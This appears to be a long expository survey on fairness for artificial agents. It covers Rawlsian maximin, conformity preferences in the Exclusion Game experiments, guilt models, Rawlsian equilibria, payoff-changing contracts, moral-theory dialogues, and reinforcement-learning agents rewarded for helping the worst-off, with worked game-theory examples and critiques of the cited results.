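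The product also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a small loss for someone worse off. With no fallback payoffs, the product ranks (2, 10) above (3, 3), because 20 is greater than 9, while the minimum ranks (3, 3) higher. The product has the advantage that its ranking stays the same if all of one person's utilities are multiplied by ten, so the modeller need not assume that one unit means the same for everyone.

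In *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice*, Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi explicitly do not assume that people behind the veil would choose maximin, so their model uses Rawls' account of motivation but not his standard of fairness. In symmetrical situations, maximin and the model's own standard select the same equal division, so experiments with such situations cannot show which standard people have in mind.

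The two standards also agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With fallback payoffs of 0, the product is 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 otherwise. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 + λ by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so Row cooperates if it expects Column to cooperate and λ is at least 1. By these definitions, two defectors also conform perfectly, because neither could have raised the product by switching to cooperation alone. Each gets 1 + λ, even though both have broken an agreement to cooperate.

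### The Exclusion Game

Sacconi and Faillo tested the model with a game in which two active players, Ann and Ben, each claim €3, €4 or €6 from a pot of €12. A third player, Cleo, has no say and gets what is left. A selfish Ann claims €6 whatever Ben does. If Ann and Ben both claim €4, all three get the same payoff and the Nash product reaches its maximum of 64. If Ann expects Ben to claim €4, doing the same is worth 4 + λ to her, so she claims €4 if λ is above 2. Both claiming €6 is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects no conformity gets no added utility from conforming.

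The 150 participants were students at the University of Trento. They first played the game without an agreement, and 59% claimed €6 in both active roles. New groups of three then voted anonymously on a rule without knowing which roles they would have. Only groups that agreed unanimously could play again, but the active players could still break the rule.

Of the 50 groups, 32 chose equal shares and 15 chose to give everything to the active players. In the equal-share groups, 43 of the 64 active players kept to the rule, and 42 of those 43 expected the other active player to do so too. Of the 21 who broke it, 16 expected the other to break it too. Across all groups, 22 of the 61 active players who had earlier claimed €6 in both roles now claimed €4.

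This is good evidence that agreement and expectations correlate with compliance, but weaker evidence that they cause it. Participants stated their expectations just after choosing, so some may have assumed that others would choose as they had. The 15 groups that left Cleo with nothing also count against the view that a veil makes people choose maximin, because each voter had a one-in-three chance of becoming Cleo.

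In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi added a control group and tested which aspect of an agreement matters. Their 332 participants played in groups of four, with three active players who each claimed 15, 18 or 20 of 60 tokens. Some groups played without an agreement. Others voted on a rule first and stayed together. In two further treatments, one active player from each group moved to another group after the vote. The newcomer learned the new group's rule in both treatments, but the group learned the newcomer's old rule in only one.

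Almost every group that voted chose equal shares, and players claimed 15 more often after an agreement than without one. Compliance was highest in groups that stayed together. Knowing that a newcomer had agreed to the same rule elsewhere made no significant difference. People therefore seem to respond to having made an agreement with each other, not just to sharing a principle. A general desire to act justly fits these results less well, because it should extend to a newcomer with the same principles.

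Participants who have produced the money themselves may agree on something other than equal shares. *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues, 2016) studied agreements about a jointly produced output. According to Cecchini Manara and colleagues, one member of each pair was randomly given ten minutes for a word-encoding task and the other was given six. Participants who took part in an agreement chose to cancel out the difference in time but to reward effort, both before and after they knew their results.

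### Three triggers for guilt

An agent could feel guilty for disappointing someone, for breaking a fair agreement or for leaving the worst-off with less than it could have. The Exclusion Game separates these triggers. Suppose the three players have agreed on equal shares, and Ann knows what Ben will claim and what Cleo expects. Let Ann have either a θ of 2, a λ of 4 or a κ of 2, depending on the trigger. Her best claim, in euros, is then:

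| Ben claims | Cleo expects | Ann avoids disappointing people | Ann keeps fair agreements | Ann protects the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If Cleo no longer expects anything, an Ann who only avoids disappointing people takes €6. An Ann with conformity preferences breaks the agreement if Ben does, although Cleo has done nothing wrong. A Rawlsian Ann claims less than her agreed share when Ben breaks the agreement, because this leaves Cleo with €3 instead of €2. One could object that this Ann loses money because of Ben's misconduct.

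An artificial agent would need different information for each trigger. To avoid disappointing people, it must estimate what each of them expects from it, and Charness and Dufwenberg point out that such beliefs are hard to observe and therefore hard to learn. To avoid guilt from blame, it needs beliefs up to the fourth order and a model of what each person can see. To keep agreements, it needs a record of who agreed to what, a measure of fairness with fallback payoffs, and beliefs about whether the others will comply and what they expect. A Rawlsian agent needs everyone's payoffs on a common scale and a forecast of the others' actions, but no model of their expectations.

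### Low expectations as an excuse

The second row of the table illustrates a serious objection to expectation-based guilt. People who are used to bad treatment expect little, so an agent can treat them badly without guilt. The agent could also lower their expectations on purpose, for instance by announcing that it never rolls the die.

Low expectations sometimes excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where players can mislead each other without guilt because nobody expects the truth. But poker players have accepted the rules and can deceive in return, and Cleo can't do either.

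One could also defend the theory as a description of what people feel, not a standard for how they should behave. The experiments support this up to a point, since people who thought others expected little of them cooperated less. But this defense doesn't help a designer decide how a machine should behave.

A third reply bases guilt on what people are entitled to expect rather than on what they do expect. If the agreement entitles Cleo to €4, Ann should act as if Cleo still expected it, even though Cleo has lost hope. The guilt then comes from breaking a norm, as in López-Pérez's model. Faillo and colleagues found that participants' choices depended more on what they thought others would do than on what they thought others considered right, so an agent built this way would behave better than many people do.

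The designer would still have to decide where entitlements come from. If they come from the group's agreement, Cleo was entitled to nothing in the 15 groups that voted to exclude the passive player, and 29 of the 30 active players in those groups could carry out the rule without guilt. A Rawlsian agent would feel guilty in those groups because it could have left Cleo with more.

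## Choosing a fair outcome together

In the Exclusion Game, groups voted on a rule, and each active player then decided whether to follow it. To act jointly, artificial agents also need a way to choose an outcome and a reason to keep the agreement. Some computer scientists have applied Rawls' principle to the joint choice, instead of building concern for the worst-off into each agent's utility function.

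### The Rawlsian equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) defines a Rawlsian equilibrium as a lottery over Pareto-optimal outcomes that maximizes the expected utility of the worst-off player. If several lotteries tie, the definition excludes any lottery for which another of them makes some player better off and no player worse off. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result.

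In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' payoffs add up to 4 if both cooperate and to 3 if only one does. So no lottery over the outcomes can give both players more than 2 on average, and both get exactly 2 only if they both cooperate with certainty. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only Rawlsian equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player could gain 1 by defecting.

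The result depends on the temptation payoff, T. Istrate considers a version with T = 4, in which tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom gives each player an expected payoff of 2, the same as mutual cooperation. If T were 5, the coin toss would give each player an expected 2.5 and would be the only Rawlsian equilibrium, even though one player would always end up with nothing.

Randomising doesn't always help the worst-off. In another of Istrate's examples, two friends want to go to a concert together. Bach gives the first friend a utility of 6 and the second a utility of 1, while Stravinsky gives them 3 and 2. Any chance of hearing Bach lowers the second friend's expected utility, so the Rawlsian equilibrium is to hear Stravinsky for certain. If the friends maximised their total utility instead, they would choose Bach.

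Istrate shows how to find a Rawlsian equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

1. Find the largest number z for which some lottery gives every player an expected utility of at least z.
2. Among the lotteries that do this, find one with the highest total expected utility.

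Step 2 puts total utility ahead of the second-worst-off player's utility. With three players, it selects expected utilities of (2, 2, 9) over (2, 5, 5), whereas leximin prefers (2, 5, 5). The calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the game's payoff table, but the table grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million possible outcomes.

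### The Kantian alternative

Istrate began with a different idea, the Kantian equilibrium developed by the economist John Roemer. Each player chooses the action that would be best for them if everyone did the same. Players who reason this way cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a payoff of 2 each is better than 1 each. Roemer recognised that the connection to Kant's philosophy is loose.

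Istrate wanted a standard that artificial agents could use in practice. It had to resemble how people behave, avoid strong assumptions about what agents know about each other's reasoning, and be easy to specify and compute. He found that Kantian equilibria have several problems:

- **Computation.** If players can randomise, deciding whether some shared strategy is worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, even in symmetric games with two players. No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.
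- **Coordination.** Suppose twenty agents can apply for a prize, and an agent wins only if nobody else applies. If they randomise independently, the best shared strategy is to apply with probability 1/20, which gives each agent a 1.9% chance of winning. A joint lottery that picks one applicant gives each a 5% chance.
- **Different roles.** The definition doesn't explain what "doing the same" means when players have different options, as a driver and a pedestrian do.

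Istrate tried to solve the coordination problem by having all the agents run one shared program, which can include a joint lottery. But this works only for some games with a symmetric structure. It is also fragile, because someone has to decide whether two programs with different code but identical behavior count as the same program.

He therefore offers the Rawlsian equilibrium, along with several similar standards, as a more modest alternative. It covers games in which players have different roles, and it agrees with the Kantian approach in symmetric coordination games, where players earn something only by choosing the same action and always earn the same amount.

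### Fairness before and after a lottery

In another of Istrate's games, two players each choose one of four options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The payoffs for matching are (10, 1), (9, 2), (8, 3) and (4, 7). Istrate uses the game to illustrate a different standard, but one can work out its Rawlsian equilibria.

Each pair of payoffs adds up to 11, so no lottery can give both players more than 5.5 on average. Choosing (8, 3) with probability 3/8 and (4, 7) with probability 5/8 achieves this:

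- The first player expects 8 × 3/8 + 4 × 5/8 = 5.5.
- The second player expects 3 × 3/8 + 7 × 5/8 = 5.5.

Yet nobody ever receives 5.5. After the draw, the worse-off player has either 3 or 4, which averages 3 × 3/8 + 4 × 5/8 = 3.625. If the players simply chose (4, 7), the worse-off player would be certain to get 4. Other lotteries also reach 5.5:

| Choice | Expected payoffs | Average of the lower payoff after the draw |
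|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) for certain | 4 and 7 | 4 |
| (8, 3) with probability 3/8, otherwise (4, 7) | 5.5 and 5.5 | 3.625 |
| (9, 2) with probability 3/10, otherwise (4, 7) | 5.5 and 5.5 | 3.4 |
| (10, 1) with probability 1/4, otherwise (4, 7) | 5.5 and 5.5 | 3.25 |

All three lotteries are Rawlsian equilibria. They tie in Istrate's calculation because they have the same total and the same expected minimum for each player. A designer could break the tie by choosing the lottery with the highest average after the draw, which is the one that uses (8, 3).

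Economists call a judgement made before the draw "ex ante" and one made after it "ex post". *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) studied how this timing affects social choices. A utilitarian can ignore the difference because the expected total equals the total of the expected payoffs, as *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) points out. For someone who cares about the minimum payoff, the two judgements can conflict, as they do here.

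*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* gives an argument for judging before the draw, and attributes to Rawls the version of the difference principle that judges after it. Suppose Alice and Bob can have (2, 2) for certain or toss a coin between (5, 1) and (1, 5). Judging after the draw favours (2, 2), since the coin toss always leaves someone with 1. But the coin toss gives each of them 3 on average, so both would do better on average if they rejected judging after the draw.

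The same paper discusses a reply by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. An egalitarian who knew how the coin would land might prefer (2, 2) either way, because both results of the coin toss are very unequal. If so, they can know they should choose it without seeing the coin. The paper answers that people in the original position care about their own interests, not equality. That answer is less useful to a designer who wants agents to protect the worst-off but has not placed them behind a veil. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) also defends judging after the draw, against Peter Diamond's criticism, which inspired the earlier example of three policies.

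The original position cannot settle the dispute in De Coninck and Van De Putte's framework, because their conditions exclude both versions. In practice, the answer should probably depend on how often the agents draw lots and how bad it is to lose. If two delivery robots draw lots for a charging point every day, each will get close to its expected payoff over a year, so it makes sense to judge fairness before the draw. If the lottery happens once and the loser suffers serious harm, a good expected payoff does little to make up for that harm.

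People often seem to judge fairness by one standard before a lottery is drawn and by another afterward. *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants most commonly chose the option that was fair before the draw, then switched to the one that was fair after it. A group can therefore agree to a lottery and then want to abandon it once its members know who lost.

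### Contracts that change the payoffs

A Rawlsian equilibrium leaves the temptation to defect in place. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, try to remove it by changing the payoffs with rewards and penalties. They require a contract to meet three conditions:

- Self-interested agents choose an outcome that is as good, by the chosen moral standard, as the best outcome of the original game.
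- The contract pays out no more than the agents' actions produce.
- Every agent expects to do at least as well with the contract as without it.

Their main theorem concerns a utilitarian standard, under which the best outcome is the one with the highest total. It claims that a suitable contract exists for every game, provided that everyone can predict what the agents would do without one. The construction works as follows in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

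1. Predict the result without a contract. Both players defect and get 1 each.
2. Find the outcome with the highest total, which is mutual cooperation with 4.
3. Subtract the total from step 1. The surplus is 4 − 2 = 2.
4. Give each player what they would have had without a contract plus an equal share of the surplus. For mutual cooperation, this is 1 + 1 = 2 each.
5. Divide the total of every other outcome in the same proportions. One-sided defection produces 3, so each player gets 1.5.
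6. If other outcomes tie for the highest total, slightly reduce their payoffs so that the players know which one to choose. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such tie.

| Row | Column | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

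A player who defects against a cooperator has to give the cooperator half of its 3 units. If the other player cooperates, Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy even for a selfish player.

Davoust and Rovatsos claim that these steps always make the chosen outcome dominant, but this is not true of coordination games. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob's paint, each gets 10 if both buy blue, 5 if both buy green, and nothing otherwise. Suppose they would both buy green without a contract. The surplus is 20 − 10 = 10, so the contract gives them 10 each for buying blue. Step 5 leaves all the other payoffs unchanged, so the new game is identical to the old one and they buy green again.

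A different contract solves the problem by making whoever bought green pay 6 to whoever bought blue if the colours differ. Buying blue then yields 10 if the other buys blue and 6 if the other buys green, while buying green yields −6 and 5 in the same two cases. Blue is now dominant, and no one outside the game pays anything. So the proof has a gap, but the example doesn't refute the theorem.

The agents also need to agree about what would happen without a contract. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver might expect the other to swerve and so expect a payoff of 3. Their expected payoffs add up to 6, but no outcome gives them more than 4 in total, so no contract could satisfy both. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that software agents could avoid this problem by showing each other their decision procedures.

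### When a contract cannot help the worst-off

If the moral standard is the lowest payoff, contracts do not guarantee the best outcome. Suppose only one player has a choice, between (9, 1) and (4, 4), where the first number is that player's payoff. Without a contract, the player chooses (9, 1). The player will therefore accept a contract only if it gives them at least 9, and the other player will accept only if it gives them at least 1. Neither outcome produces more than 10 in total, so any contract they both accept leaves the minimum at 1.

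Davoust and Rovatsos prove that games like this exist for every moral standard that sometimes favours an outcome with a lower total. The problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation has both the highest total and the highest minimum.

A weaker contract can still help if the agents' original choice falls short of the highest possible total. It moves them to the outcome with that total and gives the surplus to whoever has least. But the improvement can be tiny. Suppose the player in the example can also choose (9.2, 0.7), and does. Moving to (9, 1) raises the total from 9.9 to 10. The first player must still get 9.2, so the other gets 0.8. The contract raises the minimum by 0.1, whereas choosing (4, 4) would have raised it by 3.3.

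Each agent compares the contract with what it could get by refusing, so an agent with a strong position in the original game keeps its advantage, as men with property do in Locke's social contract. Davoust and Rovatsos' contracts have no veil of ignorance to prevent this, so they are better at preventing waste than at correcting injustice.

In Istrate's coordination game, the players' payoffs total 11 in every outcome. If they would otherwise settle on (10, 1), no contract can improve the second player's position, because the first player will not accept less than 10. The Rawlsian equilibrium, by contrast, is a lottery that gives each player an expected payoff of 5.5, but the first player would have to accept much less than 10.

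Contracts also require utility that agents can transfer, such as money. If the payoffs represent health or safety, a defector may have nothing to give that would make up for the harm. Any division of the surplus that leaves nobody worse off meets the conditions, so the agents still need a way to choose one. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that they could bargain over it.

### Dialogues about moral theories

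In *Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018), agents choose general rules instead of a single outcome. A "moral theory" is a set of rules and an order of priority for rules that conflict. Each theory has a utility for every agent, which the framework can calculate from the rules that remain after weighing conflicting arguments. For example, if a tax amnesty conflicts with a duty to pay and has priority over it, the amnesty counts towards the theory's utility and the duty does not. The paper only sketches this calculation.

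A dialogue starts with an initial theory. In each round, agents propose theories, and a fixed choice rule selects one of them. The dialogue ends when nobody proposes anything. The rule can select the theory with the highest total utility, the highest minimum utility or a Pareto-optimal result. It can also draw a proposal at random with equal probabilities, which Governatori and colleagues call an impartial choice.

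Their example involves a person with a high salary, a person who is rich because of tax evasion, and a person with a low income:

| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Crackdown: higher taxes on the rich, severe punishment for evasion, subsidies for the poor | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Leniency: higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
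| Amnesty for tax evasion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

A dialogue with the maximin choice rule could go as follows:

1. The group starts with the current rules, whose minimum is 1.
2. The agents propose the crackdown, leniency and the amnesty. Their minimums are 0, 2 and 1, so the rule selects leniency.
3. The low earner would get 6 from the crackdown instead of 2, and proposes it again. If leniency stays among the candidates, it wins by 2 to 0. If it doesn't, the crackdown is the only candidate and wins automatically.
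4. Nobody makes another proposal, and the last theory selected becomes the group's theory.

Step 3 shows why it matters to keep the current theory among the candidates. Governatori and colleagues prove that if the agents always keep it, the final theory has the highest minimum of all the theories proposed. The proof doesn't cover theories that nobody proposes. The high earner and the tax evader both prefer the amnesty to leniency, so they have a reason not to propose leniency. If the low earner doesn't propose it either, the amnesty wins.

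The other choice rules give different results. Maximising total utility selects the crackdown. According to Governatori and colleagues, the Pareto rule selects the amnesty, but by their definition all three proposals are Pareto optimal, since moving from any one to another harms somebody. The amnesty differs from the other two in making nobody worse off than under the current rules. A random draw gives the tax evader an expected utility of 5/3, which is less than the 2 that leniency guarantees everyone. The draw also gives agents a reason to submit many similar proposals, because each has an equal chance of winning.

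Under Istrate's standard, a Rawlsian equilibrium would instead be a lottery that adopts the crackdown with probability 1/4 and the amnesty with probability 3/4. This gives the three people expected utilities of 2.75, 2.25 and 2.25. The lowest is higher than the 2 that leniency guarantees, so the standard never selects leniency. After the draw, however, the worst-off person has a utility of either 0 or 1.

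The example also shows how far a maximin rule for utilities can depart from Rawls' principle. The crackdown fails under this rule because of its effect on the tax evader, who is rich. By Rawls' measure, income prospects, the low earner is worst off and gains most from the crackdown. A group that applies maximin to everyone's utility without considering why someone is badly off can end up protecting people from the consequences of their own wrongdoing.

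### Agents that break the agreement

Agents may not keep to a fair outcome they have chosen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who breaks a Rawlsian equilibrium gets 3 instead of 2. Istrate describes two safeguards for agents that run a shared program. An agent could read the others' programs and cooperate only if they all run the same one. Or a mediator could act for everyone, cooperating if all the agents have accepted the program and otherwise playing as selfish agents would. An agent that refuses the mediator then gets 1 from mutual defection instead of 2 from cooperation.

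His coordination game needs less protection because, once a public draw has selected (8, 3), a player who chooses a different option gets nothing. The second player might still demand another draw, so the agents need to agree in advance that the result is final.

Istrate also models agents that are only moderately greedy. Such an agent defects only if doing so would give it more than a certain multiple of what mutual cooperation gives. Defecting against a cooperator gives 1.5 times as much as mutual cooperation, so an agent whose multiple is 2 cooperates and one whose multiple is 1.2 defects. Istrate states that every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium for some combination of agents. His definition doesn't support this claim for mutual defection, because it assigns cooperating a value of 2 whatever the other player does and defecting against a defector a value of 0, so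 an agent would keep cooperating with a partner who always defects.

Under Davoust and Rovatsos' contract, an agent that breaks the agreement loses 0.5, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. This is the strongest protection of the three proposals, but somebody has to collect the payment. Davoust and Rovatsos think that technical mechanisms could enforce short-lived agreements between software agents. They also assume that the contract takes effect only if everyone joins. Otherwise, an agent could profit by staying out, like a fishing boat that catches more because the others have agreed to catch less.

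Governatori and colleagues' dialogues have no protection against strategic behaviour. The framework selects principles and does not analyse the agents' moves as a game. One suggested way to measure a theory's utility is to suppose that everyone follows it. That is a strong assumption in a group that includes a tax evader, who could vote for leniency and continue to evade tax. Conformity preferences might restrain him if he expected the others to comply, but a designer would have to build such preferences into artificial agents.

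An agent can also cheat before the group chooses, by misreporting its interests. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study this problem when a group uses agents' reported locations to decide where to put a shared facility. Suppose two agents are at −1 and 1 on a line, and each wants the facility nearby. The midpoint, 0, is 1 unit from each agent. But if the group always uses the midpoint of the reports, the agent at 1 can claim to be at 3 and move the facility to its own location.

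Choosing one of the two reported locations by coin toss removes the incentive to lie. If the agent at 1 tells the truth, its distance from the facility is 0 or 2, which averages 1. If it claims to be at 3, the facility ends up 2 away whichever report is chosen. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that, for agents on a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost reports is both truthful and optimal if the group judges fairness by the largest of the agents' expected distances. If the group instead averages the largest distance over the possible outcomes, the best truthful method can give a result 1.5 times that of the ideal location. Among agents who might lie, fairness before the draw is therefore easier to achieve than fairness after it. In this example, one of the two agents always ends up as far from the facility as if the other had chosen its location.

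## Learning agents rewarded for helping the worst-off

Agents that vote on outcomes or sign contracts need to know in advance what each outcome is worth to everyone. In reinforcement learning, an agent without this information tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. A designer can therefore make it help the worst-off by changing the reward.

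*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents RAWL·E agents, which are rewarded for helping the worst-off as they learn. Woodgate et al. worried that agents that learn how to behave by copying others could pick up practices that are common but wrong, such as exploiting some members of a society. RAWL·E agents therefore start with the principle of raising the lowest well-being of any agent.

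### How the reward changes

A RAWL·E agent has three modules. The interaction module selects actions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The norms module records the agent's habits and checks which ones the others share. The ethics module adjusts the reward after each action:

1. Find the lowest well-being of any agent before the action, v_min(t).
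2. Find the lowest well-being after it, v_min(t+1).
3. Set the sanction F to +ξ if the minimum rose, 0 if it stayed the same and −ξ if it fell.
4. Add the sanction to the reward r from the environment, which gives r′ = r + F.

The network then learns from r′ instead of r. In the experiments, ξ is 0.4. No other agent imposes the sanction, and its size does not depend on how far the minimum moves. The full version of the paper compares a positive sanction to the happiness of helping others and a negative one to guilt.

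Lorini's guilt formula compares the outcome with what the agent could have achieved, whereas these four steps compare it with the situation before the action. The difference matters when well-being declines by itself, as in the experiments, where every agent loses health at every time step. The minimum well-being therefore usually falls unless the worst-off agent gets food. Taken literally, the four steps would penalise an agent most of the time, even when it could do nothing to help.

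Woodgate and colleagues give a different rule when they describe their experiments. An agent gets −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action. This rule is closer to Lorini's guilt, but the published algorithm cannot apply it because the ethics module receives no information about what other actions would have done.

One can compare the two rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma by supposing that both players start with nothing:

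| Row | Column | Row's reward, before-and-after rule | Row's reward, missed-chance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 + ξ | 2 + ξ |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | −ξ |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 3 − ξ |
| Defects | Defects | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ |

Cooperating with a cooperator is a best response when ξ is at least 1 under the before-and-after rule, or at least 1/2 under the missed-chance rule. Defecting is always the better response to a defector. With ξ = 0.4, Row would defect under both rules, so a designer has to choose the size of the sanction to suit the other rewards.

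### The berry worlds

Woodgate and colleagues tested societies of four agents on a grid with 12 berries. At each step, an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it collects any berry it can reach where it stands. Eating restores health, and an agent dies when its health runs out. An agent's well-being is the time it could survive on its health and the berries in its bag.

This world has two versions, and in both some agents may need others to throw them food. In the "capabilities harvest", tall agents can pick only berries in trees and short agents only berries on the ground. In the "allotment harvest", each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

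The baseline agents use the same kind of network but have no ethics module. They also get a reward for throwing berries, so they already have some reason to cooperate.

| Action | Baseline agent's reward | RAWL·E agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eats a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throws a berry without raising the minimum | 0.5 | 0.5, or less if a negative sanction applies |
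| Throws a berry and raises the minimum | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If only the immediate reward counted, a baseline agent with a berry would always eat it, while a RAWL·E agent would throw it if that raised the minimum well-being, because the reward for throwing would then be 0.9, compared with 0.8 for eating. Eating never raises the minimum, because a berry in an agent's bag already adds as much to well-being as it would once eaten.

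Woodgate and colleagues reduced RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries so that these agents would not receive more reward overall. But the reduction also makes throwing more attractive relative to eating, even without the ethics module. Testing a third group of agents with the reduced rewards and no sanction would have shown how much of the difference comes from concern for the minimum.

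### What the agents achieved

Each society went through 2,000 episodes in each world. An episode lasted 50 steps or until every agent had died. The table gives averages from Woodgate and colleagues' full results. Inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. Values of 0.8 or more count as large.

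| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Effect size | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Inequality of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71 | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Fewest berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
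| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Length of episode | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

RAWL·E agents clearly raised the lowest well-being and made well-being more equal across agents. The results for food are weaker. They shared food more equally, but neither the fewest berries eaten by any one agent nor the total eaten rose significantly. Well-being counts berries that an agent is carrying, so some of the gain may be food that nobody had eaten by the end. Woodgate and colleagues call the effect on survival negligible, though it is statistically significant.

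These results are inconsistent with the published settings. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 at each step still has 4.5 after 50 steps, so no agent should have died and every episode should have lasted 50 steps. The simulation must have differed from its description. The comparison between the two societies may still hold, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

### Norms that emerged

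The norms module stores each behaviour as an if-then rule and gives it a fitness score. The score is the number of times the agent has used the rule, multiplied by the reward it brought and reduced as the rule ages. When the store is too full, the module deletes the rules with the lowest scores. A rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it, so in a society of four, all four must share it.

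One norm that emerged among RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when the agent's own health is high, it has a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low. In the capabilities harvest, they also developed the simpler norm "if health is high, throw". Baseline agents also developed throwing norms, but these had more specific conditions and so applied in fewer situations.

Woodgate and colleagues found that RAWL·E agents used cooperative norms more often, with average counts of 26.6 versus 14.6 in the capabilities harvest and 41.9 versus 26.3 in the allotments. They report small effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.26, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.64 and 0.54.

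A more general norm is not necessarily fairer. For example, "If health is high, throw" leaves out whether the other agent needs a berry. The network can still take need into account, because it observes everyone's well-being and it alone selects the action. In the published algorithm, the norms module only records what agents do, so an agent that departs from a norm faces no penalty, unlike a person who breaks a social norm.

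### Cha and guilt at a road junction

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, had already combined guilt with a Rawlsian standard in a framework called Cha. They simulated a junction where cars learn who should give way. When two cars are about to collide, they face a game that resembles Chicken. If both go, each gets −6. If only one goes, it gets 5. A car that stops gets −d^1.1, where d is its delay in time steps, but never less than −6.

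Cha's norms affect what the cars do. Each rule starts out neutral and becomes an obligation or a prohibition as the cars learn whether following it is beneficial. Cars that leave pass on what they have learned to new cars travelling in the same direction, so a norm can remain after the cars that developed it have left.

With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and east–west cars in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which reduced the average delay. The cars took about 25,000 time steps to learn this norm. After the researchers swapped the two roads' traffic levels, the cars reversed the norm in about 6,000 time steps.

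This norm can leave a car on the quieter road waiting for a long time. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore added guilt once the cars had settled on a norm:

guilt of car i = β × max(cost to j − cost to i − c, 0)

This is Fehr and Schmidt's penalty for being ahead, with an allowance c for small differences. Mashayekhi and colleagues cite Lorini and Mühlenbernd for the idea of guilt but do not use their formula. They set β to 0.5 and c to 4. If car i has not waited, its guilt starts when car j has waited four time steps. By then j's loss is about 4.6, so i's guilt is about 0.3. Each time i goes anyway, it lowers the value it assigns to going by the amount of its guilt, until it prefers to give way.

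Mashayekhi and colleagues use maximin to judge the cars' resulting norms, and call a society fair if no agent goes without a resource for long periods. The cars themselves do not calculate how well off the worst-off agent is. This use of maximin is somewhat closer to Rawls's than RAWL·E's is, since Rawls applied his principle to a society's institutions and not to each act.

The following numbers of cars had long delays:

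| Delay in time steps | Cars without guilt | Cars with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,917 | 2,117 |
| 5 | 948 | 973 |
| 6 | 650 | 425 |

Guilt reduced the number of cars with the longest delay by 35%. Mashayekhi and colleagues conclude that Cha promotes Rawls' maximin doctrine. However, strict maximin ranks the results with and without guilt equally, since the longest delay is six time steps in both. Leximin would rank the result with guilt higher because fewer cars wait that long.

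Inequality among the 0.1% of cars with the longest delays rose from a Gini index of almost 0 to 0.11. All of these cars waited six time steps without guilt, but some waited only five with it. A designer who tried to minimise inequality in this group would have rejected an improvement that harmed no car in it.

The cars in the table waited 425 fewer time steps in total with guilt, and Mashayekhi and colleagues say that guilt reduced the average delay. But the calculation leaves out cars that waited fewer than four time steps, and these probably include many that gave way.

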